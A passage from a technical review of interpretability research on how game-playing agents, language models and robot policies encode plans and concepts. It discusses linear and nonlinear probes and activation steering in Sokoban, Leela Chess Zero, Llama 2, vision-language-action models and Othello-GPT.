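They probed for the direction in which the agent will push the next box off a square and the direction from which it will next step onto the square, using the same five classes for both. Across the whole board, the predictions form a map of arrows showing the routes of the boxes and the agent.

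Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five classes gives these macro F1 scores for probes on a single square (1×1) and on a square with its neighbours (3×3):

| Probe input | Agent's next entry, 1×1 | Agent's next entry, 3×3 | Next box push, 1×1 | Next box push, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw puzzle | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
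| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The raw input at one square encodes only what is on that square, so a 1×1 probe on this input almost always predicts NEVER. The same probe on the cell state predicts box pushes that may be dozens of moves away. A linear model with 160 parameters cannot compute a route from one square, so the network must have done most of that computation.

The 3×3 probes gain little over the 1×1 probes on the cell state, partly because the 1×1 scores are already high. For box pushes in layers 1 and 3, adding the neighbouring squares closes about half of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 36% on the raw puzzle. Most of the information is at the square itself, as Bush and colleagues concluded, but the neighbouring squares contain some that it lacks.

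The agent could also have stored its plan as a list of its next actions in order. Bush and colleagues tested this with probes that used a whole layer and had 10,240 parameters. These probes predicted the action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw puzzle did. Bush and colleagues treat this as refuting a list, but it shows only that a linear probe cannot read one.

### How the plan changes from tick to tick

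A model-free agent could predict its own pushes without ever revising them. To see how the plan forms, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The macro F1 rose over the ticks, so the probes' predictions came closer to what the agent later did.

In hand-made levels, the arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, often for several boxes at once. The routes sometimes changed. In one level, the arrows first led a box to a target through a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and target. After a few more ticks, they led the box around the corridor by a longer route. In another level, the arrows first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues compare this process to a bidirectional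 search that works on several routes in parallel.

Part of the rise in F1 may come from how Bush and colleagues trained the probes. They used activations from the last tick of each move throughout normal play. At the first tick of a level, the memory is still nearly empty, so the probes may do worse there because the activations differ from those in the training data.

Another experiment avoids this problem because it measures only whether the agent solves the level. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. This is consistent with the agent extending a route backward from the far end and correcting its first move when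 the route reaches the entrance. However, convolutions pass information only between nearby squares, so the delay shows that information has to travel along the corridor but doesn't show that the agent compares alternative plans.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and used similar probes to explain why it sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When a circle began, the F1 of the box probe was 51% on hard levels, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent was not circling. During the circle, F1 rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent therefore seems to have learned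 to circle when its plan is poor, which gives it more time to plan.

### Steering the agent with probe directions

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk along either route to the area with the boxes. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one box along either route to a target. Without interference, the agent takes the short route.

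The researchers steered the agent by adding probe weights to its activations. They added the weights for NEVER along the short route at every step, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried 200 levels of each type with five separately trained probes, and repeated everything with random vectors of similar length:

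| Success rate (± standard deviation) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 0.0 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% ± 13.9 | 30.9% ± 25.8 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

Five sets of random vectors had an average success rate of 27.8% in the Agent-Shortcut levels, with a standard deviation of 37.9. That spread is possible only if at least one set sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels. A likely reason is that these levels offer only two routes, and almost any strong disturbance along the short one may be enough to make the agent take the other. The Box-Shortcut result in layer 3 is better evidence, because random vectors hardly ever worked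 there, while the trained probes worked four times out of five.

Bush and colleagues also used the edits to improve the agent's play. They made 200 levels with a corridor that the agent always blocked unless it had extra time. Adding a single arrow, such as one pointing into the corridor, let the agent solve many of these levels without the extra time. An edit that only disrupted the agent's route would be less likely to do this. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, an arrow for the agent's own path worked well, but an arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts in its plan at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

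The probes do well in every layer, so their accuracy would not have revealed this difference. The mismatch between probe accuracy and steering was clearer in a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per move. Probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but steering the boxes worked much better in layer 6. In a convolutional agent without memory, steering worked very well in the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate in later layers. A researcher who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would have picked the wrong layer in both agents.

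### Hard levels and a stronger edit

The shortcut levels are small and leave the agent an easy alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on the hardest set of standard levels, where greedy play fails. They combined the activations of all three layers at each square and trained probes for several concepts. They measured causal effect as the share of cases in which an edit changes the agent's action as intended. The "best case" measure counts a success if any of the alternative directions works.

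| Probe | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Researchers can sometimes decode a concept that they cannot use to steer the agent. The probe for the next box, for example, has a slightly higher F1 than the probe for the agent's moves, but editing along its direction changes the action in only about one case in twenty. The agent may compute which box comes next as a by-product of its box routes and never use the result. The low rate is also a rough control for the box-push probe, because it shows that a strong edit along a probe direction does not automatically produce the intended action.

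Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case figure because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. The agent may well resist them, but having three attempts instead of one is enough to explain the higher success rate. If each of three directions worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would work in 87% of cases, more than the 82.5% they observed. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other three probes, almost exactly as reported.

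### Why the two edits can give different answers

Taufeeque and colleagues say that they needed a different formula to see causal effects on hard levels. Instead of adding the weights once, they look for the smallest change that raises the probe's output for the chosen direction to a fixed value $\alpha$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{z}'} \lVert\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}' \ge \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \frac{\max(0,\;\alpha-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z})}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

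The shortest way to raise $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ is to move along $\mathbf{w}$, because movement perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$ adds length without raising the output. For the direction probes, the intervention also sets the outputs for the other four classes to zero.

Suppose the weights for "up" have a squared length of 4 and are perpendicular to those for "left". On a square where two routes are about equally good, the probe outputs 3 for "up" and 4 for "left". Adding the "up" weights once raises the "up" output to 7, so the decoded arrow changes from left to up. In a hard level, on a square where only one route works, the outputs might be −10 and 8. Adding the weights raises the "up" output only to −6, so the arrow still points left. The other formula with $\alpha = 10$ sets the "up" output to 10 and the "left" output to 0 on both squares.

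Bush and colleagues' edit could flip the second square if it were five times as strong, since that would raise the value for "up" from −10 to 10. But the same edit would raise the first square's value from 3 to 23, perhaps far outside its normal range. The adaptive formula avoids this overshoot by changing each square only as much as necessary. It still has to make a large change where the agent's plan is firm, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that high values of $\alpha$ caused random actions. They tried several values of $\alpha$ for each probe and chose 30 for box pushes.

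Besides using different formulas, the two studies edited different squares. Bush and colleagues edited every square on the short route at every step, so little was left to support the old plan. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was. They suggest that some edits may have failed because activations on the other squares still described the old plan and contradicted the edit. When they stopped editing after imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. A failed edit on one square therefore does not show that the agent ignores the concept.

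The agent's own path was the easier concept to steer in Bush and colleagues' levels, with success rates above 90%, but steering it had an effect of only 7.1% on hard levels. Changing the path on a hard level usually conflicts with the agent's plan for the boxes, whereas in an Agent-Shortcut level it does not, because both routes lead to the same boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from small test levels that the agent follows its box plan first and uses the path arrows as secondary guidance. Bush and colleagues came to a similar view from the errors in the decoded plans.

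The two concepts also differ slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues use the direction in which the agent will leave a square, while Bush and colleagues use the direction from which it enters. Bush and colleagues tried both definitions, and their 1×1 probes decoded the direction of leaving less well. Using that direction may partly explain the lower scores on hard levels.

### From a plan to the circuit that builds it

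Both groups agree that the agent has a plan that affects its moves, but they disagree on whether it searches. Bush and colleagues interpret the way the arrows abandon blocked routes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues say an agent searches only if it represents several competing plans, estimates a value for each and picks the best. Revising a plan doesn't meet this definition, because an agent can do that without comparing two complete plans. Their probe on a whole layer predicted the agent's overall value estimate with an $R^2$ of at least 0.977, but their probes on single squares showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

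Probes are poorly suited to settling this because they show the arrows after each tick but not what changes them. The network's weights can show more. Taufeeque and colleagues had already noticed that some of their probes were unnecessary. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 activations at each square, and every feature they could interpret already existed as a single channel. The single channels also predicted the agent's next action better than the autoencoder's features did, with an F1 5.9 points higher on average.

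Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and worked out part of the algorithm. They found that particular channels, which they call path channels, store future moves. The convolutions between these channels extend a path forward from a box and backward from a target. These convolutions encode how each action changes a position, so they form part of a learned model of the game.

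In a simplified example, a box is on square 1 of a row and a wall is on square 5. The channel for "push right" is active at square 1, and the convolution spreads this activity to squares 2, 3 and 4 over successive updates. The wall produces a negative value on square 5. The convolutions spread this value back along the path, which weakens the "push right" activity on squares 4 and 3 and allows a route that turns earlier.

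This would explain the changes that Bush and colleagues saw in the decoded plans. The negative values cancel the end of a dead-end route, so the agent can abandon it without a separate step that scores the route. Researchers can now also test the account by weakening the convolution that extends "push right", which should stop long paths to the right from growing even though the box and the target remain visible. The account covers only part of the network, so other parts may still compare routes.

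### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Chess is a harder case because the best move depends on the opponent's replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network, a transformer with one token per square, without search. McGrath and colleagues' probes had suggested that AlphaZero's network represents mate threats one move deep. Jenner and colleagues looked for moves further ahead that affect the network's choice of first move.

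They trained a bilinear probe, which combines the activations at two squares $i$ and $j$:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \mathbf{z}_i^\top W\,\mathbf{z}_j$$

The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. Its score multiplies activations from different squares, so it can detect combinations that no linear probe can, such as a rook on one square together with a queen on another. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network encodes future moves linearly. An attention head compares squares in much the same way as the probe, so the network could plausibly use the same information, but the probe does not show that it does.

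Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to gather evidence that Leela uses information about future moves to choose its current one. They took a chess puzzle and made a slightly altered version with a different solution. They copied the activations at one square from the run on the altered position into the run on the original, and measured how much less the network favoured the correct first move. Suppose the solution is a knight check, a forced king move, and then a queen move to h7. If replacing only the activations at h7 makes the network stop choosing the knight check, its first move depends on information stored at a square that the player won't move to until later. Jenner and colleagues found that patching the squares of certain future moves had unusually large effects. They also found attention heads that carry important information from the squares of later moves to those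 of earlier ones.

Patching shows that the activations at h7 matter, but not which information in them matters, because it replaces everything stored there, including facts about the current position. In this example, h7 might matter simply because it is next to the king. The probe shows that the network's activations contain the future move, and the attention heads show a path by which information from h7 can reach the first move. The three results make up for each other's weaknesses, but only for the kind of puzzle selected for the study.

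In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz (2025) extended this work and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes more than one possible continuation. The depth of this look-ahead and its effect on the network's choice of move varied greatly between positions.

Leela's network may not play a winning move even when it finds one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read out the policy that each layer would produce if it were the last. Later layers solved more puzzles overall, but in some puzzles an earlier layer's policy favored the correct move and later layers' policies did not. One possible explanation is that the network learned from millions of games which kinds of move usually work, and this prior can override a line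 it has already found. For example, a queen sacrifice loses in most positions, so a prior against it would help on average but hurt in a puzzle where it wins. In such a puzzle, a probe on a middle layer could recover the winning move but fail to predict the move Leela will play.

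## Evidence from other domains that concepts are encoded linearly

Schut and colleagues call their restriction to linear concepts a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and cite six works as evidence. Two are about board games: McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, and Neel Nanda's post on a language model trained on Othello moves. The other four are about networks that process images or text, and only two of them use linear classifiers.

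### The four studies from vision and language

Kim and colleagues used a linear classifier to find visual concepts, and described their method, TCAV, as a step toward a "human-friendly linear interpretation" of a network's internal state. They also suggested that concept methods may help people improve at tasks where a network outperforms them. Been Kim, the first author, later co-wrote both AlphaZero studies, which probably helps explain how the linear approach came to be applied to chess.

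TCAV assumes linearity without testing it. Its classifier can return only a direction, and a directional derivative exists for any smooth function. Suppose an output is $h = z_1 z_2$. The derivative along $z_1$ is $z_2$, so raising $z_1$ raises the output when $z_2$ is positive and lowers it when $z_2$ is negative. If $z_2$ is positive for 80% of the inputs and negative for the rest, the TCAV score is 0.8, but a reader can't tell from the score that the effect reverses for the other 20%. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the derivative instead of counting how often it is positive. This separates strong effects from weak ones, but a reader can't detect the reversal from the average either.

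The other linear study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), trained linear probes on language models and limited each probe to a few units, sometimes just one. The probes looked for more than 100 features, including the language of a text and facts about people. A probe with one or two weights can compute very little by itself, so its success is good evidence that the feature is easy to read from the model's activations. Of the four studies, this one is the most similar to McGrath and colleagues' work with sparse probes.

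In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) studied networks that turn a sentence into one vector. They wrote ten tasks, such as predicting the sentence's length, the tense of its main verb, or whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words, with 100,000 training sentences for each. They made the sets that large so they could train multi-layer classifiers, in case the vectors encode some properties nonlinearly. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), a study of a model trained on Othello moves, cites the paper as a precedent for its two-layer nonlinear probe. A high score from such a classifier shows that a property is decodable, but not that the vectors encode it as a direction.

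One of Conneau and colleagues' baselines says more about linearity than the main experiment does. They averaged ready-made vectors for the words in a sentence, and the average did very well at predicting tense. If tense is a direction $\mathbf{w}$ in the space of word vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$, this is what one would expect, because averaging preserves scores along a direction:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i$$

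The average therefore gives the prevailing tense of the sentence. That tense matched the main verb's tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, so a classifier can score well on this task by relying on the prevailing tense, without finding the main verb.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used probes to predict eight kinds of label from the activations of the language model BERT, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, and which expressions refer to the same thing. On average, the labels became decodable across BERT's layers in the order in which older language software computed them, with parts of speech first and reference last. Individual sentences could deviate from this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and switched to an organisation only after they had identified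 it as the thing being smoked.

The classifier, known as an edge probe, is not linear. According to *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023), it mixes all the layers with learned weights, uses attention to combine the pieces of each phrase, and passes the result to a multi-layer network. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a common criticism of such probes, that a high score may come from the probe's own power.

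Schut and colleagues' phrase "linear probing and related techniques" is broad enough to cover all four studies, but the two that used nonlinear classifiers are not evidence that concepts are encoded linearly rather than in some other way.

### Directions for gender, place, time and truth

Work that Schut and colleagues do not cite provides better support. In the best-known result, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig showed in 2013 that simple arithmetic on word vectors can solve analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The difference between "king" and "queen" is therefore roughly parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", as expected if gender is a direction. The example slightly overstates how well the method works, because the search excludes the three words in the question. If they are included,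 the nearest word is often "king" itself.

Ten years later, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to the Llama 2 language models. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news stories. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better, which is much stronger evidence for linear encoding than a good linear score alone. The linear probes did worse on countries they had not seen in training, so part of their success probably came from learning which region a name belongs to.

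Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. A probe trained only on comparisons between numbers also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary. This transfer is better evidence that the direction represents truth than a high score on held-out statements of the same kind, because something that merely correlates with truth in one topic is unlikely to do so in the other. Adding the direction to a model's activations could make the model treat false statements as true. Using the difference of class means as the direction changed the output more than using the weights of a logistic probe, though both classified about equally well. This agrees with what Pahde and colleagues found in image classifiers.

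Beckmann and Queloz describe a steering experiment in which Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. The feature reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present, which rules out a general "famous landmark" feature. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. An edit that large takes the activations far outside their usual range, but general disruption would not be expected to make the model talk about one particular bridge, so the later layers must respond to this direction in a specific way.

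Adding ordinary probe weights to a model's activations can also steer its output. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) did this with models that describe traffic scenes. In its examples, the description of the targeted object changed and the rest stayed accurate, but the examples do not establish how often such steering works.

### Robot policies

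The most recent evidence comes from robotics, which is closer to game playing because the networks choose actions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations, so these models are not reinforcement-learning agents. Some of their concept directions may also come from the pretraining.

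Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted linear probes to four such models. The probes recovered the position of the robot's hand with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.99. Three of the models can receive the robot's own position readings as input, so their scores may show only that the models preserve this information. The fourth, OpenVLA, receives a single image without those readings, so its score is a stronger result.

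The probes predicted the models' upcoming movements much less well, especially on recordings from real robots. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that real movements are noisier, so a low score need not mean that the encoding is less linear. They fitted only linear probes. A nonlinear probe on the same activations could have helped to show whether the low scores came from noise or from a less linear encoding.

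They then steered the model π0.5. Their edit is the adaptive one that Taufeeque and colleagues used in Sokoban, with a target range in place of a single value. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted:

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Older steering method | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
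| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The wine bottle task ran in a simulator, and the other three tasks used a real arm, with 50 attempts each. None of the comparisons used a random vector of the same length. Luck could therefore explain a success in any one task, as in some of the Sokoban levels, but it is less likely to explain all four.

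Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, decoded the fraction of a task that remains. In successful runs, a linear probe on π0.5 reached an $R^2$ of 0.83. The same kind of probe reached 0.69 on PaliGemma, the image-and-text network from which π0.5 was built. This baseline shows how well a probe can decode progress from a network that has not been trained on actions. Familiarity with the scenes may account for part of the gap, since π0.5 had been fine-tuned on these tasks. A probe on a third network, fine-tuned on videos of the same tasks but not on actions, reached 0.76. The researchers used their probe to detect when a robot is falling behind, but they did not intervene on the direction.

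### When the direction depends on the action

A robot has to anticipate what its movements will do. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore asked whether a probe can predict where an object will be after a planned sequence of eight actions. Their probe has the form

$$\hat{\psi} = \mathbf{z}\cdot\boldsymbol{\gamma}(\mathbf{u})$$

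where $\psi$ is a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the planned sequence. For any one plan, the prediction is linear in the activations. A different plan has a different direction, however, so no single concept vector stands for "where the mug will be".

They tested this on a version of OpenVLA in a task with two mugs. In a simulator, they tried 32 plans from each of 404 situations and measured how far the mugs moved. The probe predicted the movement with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.98 in held-out episodes. A simpler probe, built on the assumption that a plan has the same effect in every situation, reached 0.80 to 0.95. Nonlinear probes improved on the first probe's $R^2$ by at most 0.03, so a linear readout misses very little about these quantities, provided that its direction can change with the plan.

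A conventional probe with one fixed direction predicted the mugs' current heights almost perfectly. For their heights after the plan, its $R^2$ was only 0.64 and 0.62, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 for the full probe. In chess, Schut and colleagues look for one fixed vector for each plan, which may similarly capture only the part of a dynamic concept that doesn't depend on the moves.

Jeong and colleagues also compared several directions for steering. They moved the activations by the same distance each time and measured the effect in millimetres:

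| Quantity to increase | Probe combined with the action head | Probe direction alone | Fixed probe direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Height of the robot's hand | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |

The usual probe, a fixed direction, moved all three quantities the wrong way. Jeong and colleagues succeeded with the gradient of the predicted quantity, which they recompute for every situation. This gradient also accounts for how the action head, the last part of the network, turns activations into movements. Any smooth network has such a gradient, however it encodes concepts, so success with it is weaker evidence for a concept direction than success with one vector that works in every situation.

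*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers robots with a conceptor, a matrix that strengthens or weakens many directions at once, rather than with a single direction. In successful steered runs, the activations moved towards those of ordinary successful runs, while in failed runs the shift was partial or disappeared. The activations depend on the camera images, so success itself would produce some of this resemblance. If steering towards success requires a group of directions, the encoding may still be linear in a broad sense, but a method that returns one vector would recover only part of it.

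### Why networks might encode concepts as directions

The most general explanation for linear encoding is that each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so a single unit can detect a concept encoded as a direction.

Other encodings cost more but remain possible. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two units is active, with each unit at 0 or 1. As in the example with the rook and queen, no single weighted sum separates the two cases, but two units in the next layer can do it together:

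$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$$

The network needs two units instead of one, and has to add their outputs in another layer. Training may favour the encoding that needs only one unit, but this isn't guaranteed. The argument also applies only to concepts that later layers use.

A more specific explanation starts from how language models choose the next word. The last layer produces a vector $\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)$ for the text so far, and each word $y$ has an output vector $\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y)$. The probability of a word is proportional to $e^{\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)\cdot\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y)}$, so the odds between two words depend on a direction:

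$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = \boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)\cdot\big(\boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{queen}) - \boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{king})\big)$$

Now suppose that the odds of "queen" against "king" always equal the odds of "woman" against "man", because both depend only on whether the text is about a female person. The two differences then have the same inner product with $\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)$ for every text. If the vectors $\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)$ span the whole space, the differences must be equal:

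$$\boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{queen}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{king}) - \boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{man}) + \boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{woman})$$

The arithmetic in the 2013 word-vector analogy holds only roughly, because the odds behind it match only roughly in real text. Jiang and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in a simplified model where hidden concepts generate both the text and the next word. They show that linear representations are favoured by the combination of training to predict the next word and the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find.

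Park and colleagues (2023) ask what "linear" should mean in such a model. Besides the directions for measuring and for changing a concept, they consider directions in the differences between output vectors. The inner product that relates all three cannot be the ordinary one, because ordinary angles are arbitrary. Multiply every $\boldsymbol{\lambda}(x)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y)$ by the inverse of its transpose. All the inner products between the two stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But with

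$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. The angle between two concept vectors therefore says nothing about the model unless the inner product allows for such changes. Park and colleagues use

$$\langle\boldsymbol{\gamma},\boldsymbol{\gamma}'\rangle = \boldsymbol{\gamma}^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})^{-1}\,\boldsymbol{\gamma}'$$

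where the covariance is over the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. The matrix $A$ cancels out of this expression. Multiplying a measuring direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})^{-1}$ also turns it into the matching steering direction. Haufe and colleagues' formula does a similar job with the covariance of the activations.

### Which reasons carry over to game agents

The argument from weighted sums also applies to AlphaZero, but mainly to directions among the channels at each square. AlphaZero's convolutions read only a small patch at a time and apply the same weights everywhere on the board, so we would expect a concept to have the same direction at every square. The argument gives much less reason to expect the board-wide directions that whole-board probes are used to find. It therefore fits local concepts, such as "a box will leave this square to the right", better than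 it fits king safety.

It also applies less directly to the Sokoban agent's cell state. In a standard ConvLSTM, the network squashes each number in the cell state with a tanh function and multiplies it by a gate whose value depends on the current input, then passes the result to other layers. These steps can rescale the components of a direction in the cell state by different amounts at different moments.

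AlphaZero shares part of the setting that Jiang and colleagues analyse. Its policy head ends in a softmax over moves and is trained to match the search's probabilities with the same kind of loss that language models use. The log-odds between two moves are therefore linear in the last hidden layer of the policy head. The rest of the argument does not apply to AlphaZero, because it requires many pairs of outputs that differ in one concept. Language has dozens of these, such as "king" and "queen", but chess has no list of move pairs whose odds all shift by the same amount when the king becomes unsafe, because the effect depends on the position. Even with such a list, the argument would cover only the last hidden layer, whereas McGrath and colleagues found most human concepts in earlier layers.

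The argument is weaker still for an agent that learns only from rewards. The Sokoban agent has to make good moves likely, but it has no target probabilities to match. Jeong and colleagues similarly point out that language models have output vectors that tie a concept to a direction, while robot policies have no equivalent for an object's future position.

Park and colleagues' inner product has no direct counterpart in AlphaZero's middle layers, because those layers have no vocabulary. The problem it solves is also smaller there, because ReLU acts on each channel separately. Mixing the channels with a matrix like $A$ would change which values become zero, and so change what the network computes. Individual channels therefore have a special status that individual coordinates in a language model's last layer lack. This may be why Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels did as well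 as autoencoder features in their Sokoban agent, which also applies its nonlinear functions to each channel separately.

### Linear searches and the selection effect

The evidence from other domains supports the readout claim most strongly. Linear probes recover many kinds of concept, from verb tense to a robot's progress on a task. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers also tried nonlinear probes and gained little, as with places and dates in Llama 2 and the movements of the mugs. A linear score close to 1 is nearly as strong, since any other probe could improve on it only slightly.

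The evidence that networks use concept directions is limited to particular directions in particular networks. The directions for truth, the Golden Gate Bridge and the robots' choice of grasp all passed an intervention test, but Jeong and colleagues' fixed directions pushed objects the wrong way. Success with some directions therefore doesn't guarantee that a network uses another direction found by a probe.

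Successful linear probes cannot establish that all concepts are encoded linearly, no matter how many there are. Suppose a layer encodes 100 concepts, 60 as directions and 40 in some other way. A team that tests all of them with linear probes will report 60 successes. The 40 failures will look the same as failures on concepts the network never learned, so the team will probably report those concepts as absent or leave them out. Anyone who reads only about the successes will conclude that the layer encodes every concept linearly, and would conclude the same if only 10 of the 100 were encoded as directions.

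Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and every one is a direction by construction. So are the concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that purely linear representations still yield useful concepts. That is enough for their purpose, which requires only that some useful concepts are directions, but it leaves open whether they found most of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts or a small fraction.

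The choice of concepts adds to the bias. Researchers tend to test properties that are easy to label, and later studies reuse the successes as standard examples. A fairer test would fix the list of concepts in advance, fit linear and nonlinear probes to the same activations, repeat both on an untrained network, and report every result. Li and colleagues came close to this with their Othello model, where linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares and nonlinear probes as few as 1.7%.

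## What linear probes miss

A linear probe can fail when a concept depends on how two activations combine, as in the example with the rook and the queen. Take a layer with two units that each output 0 or 1, and a concept that is present at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but absent at (0, 1) and (1, 0). A straight line can put at most three of these four points on the correct side. Yet the two units together determine the concept exactly, and a probe can read it perfectly if the researcher adds the product $z_1z_2$ as a third input:

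$$g = 1 - z_1 - z_2 + 2z_1z_2$$

This score is 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 at the other two points. The fitting method stays the same, because the probe is still linear in its three inputs.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

The best-known case of this kind is Othello-GPT, where Li and colleagues' linear probes failed. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that takes a list of moves as input and predicts a legal next move. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, without reinforcement learning and without being shown the board. Li and colleagues report that its top prediction is illegal 0.01% of the time.

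The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was right on 79.6% of squares and the best two-layer probe on 98.3%. On an untrained network, the same two kinds of probe reached only 73.3% and 74.6%. The nonlinear probe therefore could not recover the board from arbitrary activations, and the results suggested that the model encodes the board nonlinearly.

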